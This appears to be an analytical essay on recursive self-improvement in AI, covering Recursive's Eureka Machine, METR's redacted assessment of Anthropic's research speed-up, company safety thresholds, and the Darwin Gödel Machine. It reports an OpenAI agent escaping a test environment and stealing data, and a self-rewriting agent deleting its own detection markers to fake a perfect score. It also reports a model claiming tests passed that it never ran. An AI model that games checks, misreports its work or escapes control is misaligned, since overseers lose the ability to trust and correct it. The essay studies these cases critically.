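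Anyone with the weights can do that kind of retraining, and there are newer methods. In a November experiment reported in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, some graded mathematics problems and a programming workspace without training tools. The best of eight sessions raised the model's accuracy on held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in a few hours on one chip. But in five of the eight sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Flint is similar in total size, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, and nobody has shown that the method works on that type.

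The Rio Times also describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit this small more likely unlocked an ability the model already had than gave it a new one. Either way, most of the skill came from Astra. Someone who downloads Flint can do much more with it if they also have access to a strong model, but the same is true of any open model.

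The published account lets a competent laboratory cut its own output layer to 4 bits, or try the cheaper recovery stage, without repeating the experiments that led to these changes. No one can take these findings back, but they are mostly about running models cheaply, so they give rivals less help in building stronger models than a detailed training recipe would have. A list of changes that worked also gives little guidance on what to change next, which is the Eureka Machine's purpose.

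Even with the Eureka Machine's code, most people would lack Recursive's computing power. The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill* reports that the company has about 25 employees and has committed about $410 million to a cloud computing contract with Amazon. That is around $16 million per employee over several years. A university group with the same code and a few dozen chips could run the same kind of search, but far less of it.

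Flint therefore seems to have little of the research ability of the process that made it. How much of that ability a published model shares depends on how good it is at the work that produced it, and a coding model that needs close direction is not very good at AI research. If a model could do the Eureka Machine's job equally well, publishing its weights would release the research system too. Recursive self-improvement involves such a model, because each improved version carries out the next round. So publishing the models while keeping the research system private works only until the system becomes recursive. Recursive would have to give up that policy, or accept the consequences, at about the point where it reached its goal.

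Outsiders also can't learn much from the release about how far such a process can go. They can test Flint's speed and coding ability, and nobody can secretly weaken their copy, as Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable's answers. But the weights don't show which decisions the Eureka Machine made, how many of its ideas failed, or whether its gains were shrinking by the fourth month. The experiment logs might, and Recursive could publish those without publishing the system.

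### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over the question and counts himself among those who worry. He gives three reasons for going ahead.

The first is the benefits. Clune thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without wrecking the environment and give everyone a nearly free education. He thinks these gains outweigh the risks, but he doesn't quantify either. A good reply accepts the benefits but questions whether they require AI that improves itself. Researchers at Facebook have called self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind" and propose that people and AI develop superintelligence together, according to *Import AI 437*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. If that route leads to the same cures more safely but later, Clune has to argue that getting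 them sooner is worth the extra risk.

The time saved could matter a lot, since people die of leukaemia and Alzheimer's disease every day. Suppose superintelligence would bring equal benefits every year for 1,000 years, and the slower route delays them by ten years. The delay loses 1% of the total, so the faster route is worth taking only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. If the benefits lasted only 100 years, the delay would lose 10%, and we could accept about ten times as much added risk. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today can therefore reasonably be in more of a hurry than someone who cares equally about distant generations. The calculation also makes the faster route look better than it is, because it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people already alive.

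Clune's co-founder, Socher, sees less risk. According to Infobae, he called the fears closer to science fiction than to real risk and said that people will always be able to interrupt the process. But they would have to notice the problem first, and Schlak reports that when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment in July and stole data from another company, nobody discovered it for several days.

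Clune's second reason is that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. Many people in the field say something similar, and the argument is appealingly modest because it considers only what one person can change. But even if self-improving AI is inevitable, it matters a great deal when it arrives. Clune told Der Spiegel that he saw a 10% chance of it within two years and a 50% chance within five, which leaves an even chance that it takes longer. A company with $650 million may well bring the date forward, leaving less time for safety research.

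Someone may also still stop it. According to Infobae, several bills in the US Congress would ban the technique outright. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western laboratories, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. This is weak evidence that a slowdown will happen, since neither the bills nor the petition is binding, but it does show that some of the people whose work supposedly makes the outcome inevitable would prefer a different one. If enough developers go ahead because they expect the others to, their belief that the outcome is inevitable helps make it so. Proposals for a common capability limit try to solve this problem.

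Even if self-improving AI is coming, it follows only that careful people should work on making it safe, not that they should found a company to build it. Clune could answer that those who build a technology have the most say over its design, and that safety researchers need access to the strongest systems. That is plausible, but it works only if Recursive is more careful than whoever would have taken its place, and stays careful despite competition and its investors' expectations.

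The third reason is that self-improvement can help make AI safer. Clune and others at Recursive have worked on several methods that automatically search for weaknesses in models. Rainbow Teaming, for example, generates many kinds of hostile prompts to see which ones succeed. Clune argues that such methods can reveal surprising abilities and failures in leading models and help developers patch them. This is probably his best argument, since people can't think of every attack themselves. But he and his colleagues published these methods in 2024 and 2025, before Recursive had built the Eureka Machine, so useful work like this doesn't require a self-improving system.

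A research loop may also speed up safety work less than it speeds up everything else. Recursive chose its June tasks because they had clear measures, little random variation and scoring that it could protect against reward hacking. Training speed has all of these properties, but honesty, or good behaviour when nobody is watching, has hardly any. If a loop's scoring can't distinguish a safer model from one that merely scores as safer, the loop may select the second. Yang considers verification the main gap on the way to autonomous systems. If he is right, that gap will hold back automated safety research for longer than automated work on speed, and a company that automates whatever it can measure will make its models faster and more capable well before it makes them safer.

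## Anthropic's faster research: a safety threshold met and evidence withheld

Recursive has not reported how much time the Eureka Machine saves its staff. Anthropic has published several figures on how much AI helps its own research, and in August 2026 it gave METR, the evaluation group that had earlier tested Mythos 5, access to internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Five days after publication, it declared that it had met its AI research threshold.

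### What Anthropic measured

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure is the percentage of merged lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude, and it probably understates Claude's share because the records have gaps. It is a poor measure of who did the thinking, because an engineer who decides what to build and explains it carefully gets no credit if Claude writes all the code.

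In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa, a METR researcher speaking for himself, pointed out that faster coding can increase the amount of code only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and review, even instant coding would only double output. An eightfold rise means either that planning and review have also become faster, or that engineers now write much more code for each hour of planning. In the second case, they may just be trying more ideas, without a larger share of them being good.

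The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic staff reported comes from a poll of 130 people in March. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same projects without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

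Other measures test whether Claude can do particular parts of research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The improvement between models is impressive, but the size of the 52-times speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The Eureka Machine saved about 3% on a training run that many people had already optimised.

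Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

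Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%, but the selection favoured the models because the researcher had gone wrong each time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall, so the researchers still seem to have better judgement. Claude also judges whether ordinary coding sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage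 points in six months, though a model may overrate work that resembles its own.

Anthropic reported in a September update that Claude leads 26% of its model research. Of all the published figures, this comes closest to measuring how much Claude directs research rather than how much labour it does. It also depends the most on definitions, because somebody has to divide research into pieces and decide what counts as leading one. If Claude led many small projects and people led the few that mattered most, 26% would overstate Claude's importance. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, which I don't think can be taken for granted.

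None of these measures gives the speed of the whole research process. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Its engineers already produce code faster than people can review it.

### METR's estimate

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating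 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main published evidence is a comparison of how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

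Bot Mutiny reports that the slope ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider therefore could not have made METR's estimate from public data. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

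METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. For example, if Anthropic's progress had doubled from 100 units a year to 200, AI would account for 80 of the extra 100 units. Without AI, the company would be making 120 units a year, assuming the causes simply add together. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It had no comparable group of Anthropic researchers working without AI, so it had to infer the share from less direct evidence.

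In informal polls in October, staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them. Even if the answers were right, the company could be moving only twice as fast. If the staff work that AI speeds up twelvefold had taken 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and the rest went on things like waiting for training runs to finish, the whole process would now take half as long.

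METR gives reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better than it is. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

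Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test for self-sustaining acceleration: whether it would continue if people stopped adding resources. A doubling of research speed does not pass this test by itself, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before. We would also see a doubling if AI assistance had doubled the speed of research once, with no further gains. To distinguish this from a feedback ratio above 1, METR would need to know whether each new model adds more to research than the last one did.

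METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, so it isn't confident about this either. Staff also told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and does not yet do much of it alone, although there were signs that this would soon change.

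### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's AI research threshold is the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain below a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that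 one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is narrowly consistent with the public statement. At that rate, two years of progress take about 371 days, compared with 365 at a factor of two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

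On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company observes or expects the speed-up.

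Counting expectations makes sense for an early warning. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that waited until it was sure of a factor of two might be well past it by then. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. An interviewee in Field, Douglas and Krueger's study of AI researchers' views also said that the more concrete a threshold like this is, the less closely it follows the danger people care about. "Two years in one" is concrete enough to calculate, but fast progress is dangerous because safety work may not keep up, and whether it can keep up with a doubled pace could vary from year to year.

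The declaration did not stop Anthropic from selling or using its models. It had put Fable 5.2 on general sale the day before. Security and monitoring conditions govern how the company works, but it can still decide how much of its research to hand to AI.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar provisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one level for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, and a higher one for AI that could do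 all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

| Threshold | Main consequence | Limits public release? | Limits internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: two years of progress in one | Protection against theft, internal monitoring | No | Sets conditions, but no limit on amount |
| OpenAI, High | Stronger security | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Yes | Yes |
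| Google DeepMind, both levels | Stronger security, and a review of the written case that the system is safe | Yes, until the review | Yes, for large-scale use |

OpenAI's Critical level is the strictest of these on paper, but a company would reach it very late. Anthropic's measured speed-up is about twofold, far below the fivefold speed-up OpenAI specifies. Google DeepMind's review comes sooner and explicitly covers internal use, but the company conducts the review itself and decides when its progress counts as substantially faster.

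### What withholding a model leaves untouched

Keeping a model private does not stop its developer from using it to speed up AI development, and the developer has more chips, better data and a stronger reason to do so than any other user. The Fable 5 restriction did not prevent this either, since it applied to customers and not to Anthropic's researchers. Most arguments about releasing a model instead assume that the danger begins when other people get it, which is mostly true of hacking tools. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, it kept a hacking capability from criminals, and its own staff were not going to use the model for attacks.

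METR's data support the objection, because the models behind the recent speedup in Anthropic's research included three that the company had not released. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, they finished training between July and October.

Withholding a model may even speed up its developer's research. Chips that are serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Suppose a company uses 40% of its chips for customers and 60% for research. If withholding its newest model lets it move a quarter of the customer chips to research, research gets 70% of the chips, about 17% more than before. But the company would also sell less, which would leave it less money for its next round of chips. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily the company can raise money from investors.

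A model can also harm people outside the company before its release, as unreleased OpenAI agents did during an evaluation in July 2026. METR had argued in a January 2025 article, listed in its *Updates*, that testing models before public release is not enough because they can be dangerous earlier. This makes the monitoring of internal use that Anthropic's threshold calls for especially important. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported similar results for OpenAI in October. It is good that both companies allowed these tests, which help them find and fix vulnerabilities, but the results are a reason not to assume that the monitoring catches everything.

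Internal use is easier to control than public release, which is a good reason to withhold a dangerous model. A company knows who its staff are, can record what they and their agents do, and can stop at once, as OpenAI did in July. Millions of customers are much harder to watch. But this doesn't show that the developer will use its control. Pausing its own research would set a company back far more than refusing a few customers, and outsiders won't see it decide not to pause.

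So withholding a model helps prevent misuse by others and slows down rivals, but a company would have to limit its own use of the model to slow AI development as a whole. It could cap the share of its research compute that runs without human direction, or require a person to approve any change an agent makes to the next model's training. Either limit would slow the company down, as intended, but rivals that adopted neither would gain an advantage.

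### What researchers expected

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them already named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine at universities.

Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Opinions were more divided on the narrower question of what AI companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected them to release it. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments, or expected something in between.

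Those who expected secrecy mostly pointed to competition (12 interviews) and limited compute (10). One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers at anything near cost would be foolish. The main argument against expecting secrecy, also raised in 10 interviews, was that companies need money. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because AI companies need to raise about $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Three interviewees doubted that companies could keep such an advantage even if they tried, since employees change jobs and others make the same discoveries.

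A year later, both groups look partly right. Anthropic sold a very strong model to everyone and was using stronger ones internally. One interviewee had predicted roughly this, expecting companies to keep their largest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its answers. Anthropic's case differs in that Fable 5 had the same weights as its restricted counterpart, and the models Anthropic kept internal were newer. The public is therefore behind mainly in time, and the delay matters more when the company is progressing faster. If progress is twice as fast as before, keeping a model internal for six months leaves the public as far behind as a one-year delay would have previously.

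The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues found some participants through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations. They invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Claude sorted the transcripts into categories used for some of the counts, and only one person developed the themes.

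The interviewees split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when a system crosses them. One called checking compliance "a nightmare". Almost all favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more insight into how it uses AI internally. People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible can still support such reports, because they would help show who is right. METR's assessment was the most thorough attempt so far to provide such insight, but Anthropic cut most of the assessment's best evidence before the public saw it.

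### Should Anthropic have published the evidence?

METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the report's conclusions depended on them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

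Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

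The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked through much of this dilemma in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people can use new discoveries. In the long run, he worried that sharing technical work would keep competitors close together, so the leader might cut corners to stay ahead instead of using some of its lead to work on safety. Bostrom also stressed that a developer can choose what to be open about, for example by publishing its safety methods and goals while keeping its algorithms secret. He thought openness about safety and goals was probably good on balance.

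By this reasoning, Anthropic should hide its training methods, but only if it uses the resulting lead for safety. The argument doesn't support using secrecy to go faster, and METR found that Anthropic was going faster. The company could reply that it has called for a slowdown and would join a verified one. Until it slows down, however, outsiders have to trust that it will use the lead for safety, as Bostrom intended.

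Publishing even the headline figure could do some harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between AI developers and finds that knowing more about one another's capabilities can make them take more risks. A rival that reads "twice as fast" learns that heavy use of AI speeds up research, and may copy the strategy even without the details. But the rival probably knew this already, and governments would struggle to prepare for the acceleration if nobody told them about it.

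In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more practical test, which is whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. The answer depends on whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can apply it, and whether a defence exists that people can find and spread. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders because they can write a patch and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI, since many harms from AI have no such patch.

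In the case of METR's redactions, the "attackers" are developers who would use the findings to go faster without adequate safeguards, and the defenders are regulators, safety researchers and other evaluators. A detail of how Anthropic trains its models more efficiently should clearly be withheld, because a competent rival could apply it within weeks and a regulator could do almost nothing with it. The exact wording of a staff poll is at the other extreme, because it would help others judge the answers but would not help anyone train a model. The share of the research budget spent on running AI agents is a little more sensitive, but Cunningham and colleagues had good reason to want this number, and a rounded figure would hardly help a rival.

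The analysis of bottlenecks is the difficult case. If Anthropic had found that a shortage of chips for experiments was about to hold it back, rivals would know to buy more of them, and governments would know that limiting chips could slow the process down. A sensible compromise would be to give such findings to a few governments and a second evaluator under confidentiality, and to publish them a year later, when most rivals would have learned them anyway. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

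OpenAI has taken a different position on secrecy, at least in principle. In December 2025, it described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). This need not contradict Anthropic's position, because information about risks is distinct from information about methods. However, evidence on why research is speeding up tends to contain both.

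The redactions don't look like an attempt to hide embarrassing conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish, less than a week before an amended filing for its share sale, that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although a weaker agreement would have let it veto the whole review. That review drew only on the company's risk report, however, so there was less to protect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. Anthropic made the heavy cuts when the subject was what makes research faster. As with the Fable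 5 restriction, that fits both its stated reason and its commercial interest.

### Trusting one evaluator

METR admits that, because of the redactions, the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. That is harder to accept because METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second group with the same data could reasonably have reached a different number. Outsiders can't tell whether that number would have been nearer to 1.3, which would mean a useful tool, or to 3, which could mean a runaway process.

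The conclusions are still informative. Before the assessment, METR's staff thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends so much on compute. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the data, which makes their report stronger evidence than the same report from people who had predicted an acceleration. Some disagreement remained within the team, though, and outsiders can't see which evidence persuaded the majority or how the dissenters interpreted it.

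METR also needs companies to invite it back, and a company that disliked one assessment could refuse the next. Its criticism of the August report suggests that this hasn't made it timid. But the system depends on everyone involved continuing to behave well, because the public learns about the most important trend in AI from a single nonprofit, at the invitation of the company concerned and after that company has edited the text.

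The August risk report is the most concrete example of what outsiders lose when evidence is withheld. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, but privately considered it plausible that it had. Whether a safety threshold applied depended on this difference, and the public found out only because METR had read both versions of the report. No one has published a similar comparison for other companies.

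Outsiders also lack the evidence that bears most directly on how far self-improvement can go. Anthropic has data from some of the largest training runs in the world on whether efficiency gains are shrinking and which resource will run out first. Researchers without those data have to build their own self-improving systems at a scale they can afford, then work out how much the results apply to the large ones.

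## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: self-rewriting agents published openly

Researchers at universities and companies have built several such systems and published the code. Two of the best documented are the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, and Hyperagents (2026), developed largely at Meta, which can also rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites. Both papers have Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia as first author and Jeff Clune, who later co-founded Recursive, as a co-author. Both teams published their research loop, which users run with a model they supply. Recursive published a model but did not release its loop.

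### From proof to testing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, its own measure of success. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until capable language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the proof with testing.

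Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* why it is impractical to prove that a change will help. The benefit of even a seemingly obvious improvement to a coding agent, such as a tool for running tests, depends on the task and on the model's training, and a tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would have to prove how a network with billions of weights will react to it.

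Testing a change is much easier than proving that it helps, but the result is less certain. Suppose an agent can solve 40% of all tasks of one kind. On a random sample of 60 of them, it will 19 times out of 20 score between about 28% and 52%, so a small improvement may be luck. An agent may also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system that relied on testing. It used a language model and a short "improver" program to improve other programs, then applied the improver to its own code. It scored each improver on the quality of the programs that improver produced. Zhang and colleagues object that being good at the scored tasks does not always make a system good at improving itself. They therefore chose coding tasks, since rewriting an agent's code is itself a coding task.

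### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The process starts with one simple agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the logs of a task it failed, and proposes one improvement.
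3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get a further 140.
5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance that the program picks a given parent is proportional to a weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

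Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. This helps because some changes improve results only in later generations. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

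### What 80 rounds achieved

That benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. The most useful changes were fairly ordinary. For example, agents added an editing tool that replaces a single passage instead of the whole file, and began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

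Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the process removed or changed. The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent does all the rewriting | 39% | 28% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
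| No archive; the parent is always the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

When the starting agent did all the rewriting, there was no recursion, because no improved agent ever produced the next one. That version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary search with an archive, and recursion added the rest. The full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas the runs without self-rewriting or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Those runs could have continued for longer on the same budget, though the gains without self-rewriting had already tapered off.

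There is more direct evidence that the agents became better at rewriting themselves. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the rewriting.

The scores should be treated with some caution. The best agent scored 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both, so picking the winner on a small sample exaggerated its lead. On SWE-bench, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so SWE-bench was not strictly a held-out test. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and found no sign of memorised solutions. It is more reassuring that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution.

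According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the combined index, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the version of SWE-bench used here was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The 30-point rise is still meaningful, since the starting agent and the best agent used the same model and so had the same advantage from training. But we can't use the 50% score to compare the best agent with current ones.

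### An agent that removed its own check

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was only imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score of 2 after just two rewrites. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented results from the output, but a loop that selects by score alone would have ranked it below the agent that cheated.

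The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, which cheated more often when they could see it. But the markers were in code that the agents could edit, so they could still change part of the check. The archive at least recorded every change, so people could see how the agent had got its score.

### Hyperagents: rewriting the rewriter

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its second step, in which a model looks for the next improvement by following instructions that people wrote. It also works best on coding tasks, because an agent that got better at, for example, writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

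*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites code into one program. The rewriter may edit all of it, including itself. It starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was no better than the old system. It did much better outside coding. Its score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. Its score at writing reward functions, the formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot, rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard function.

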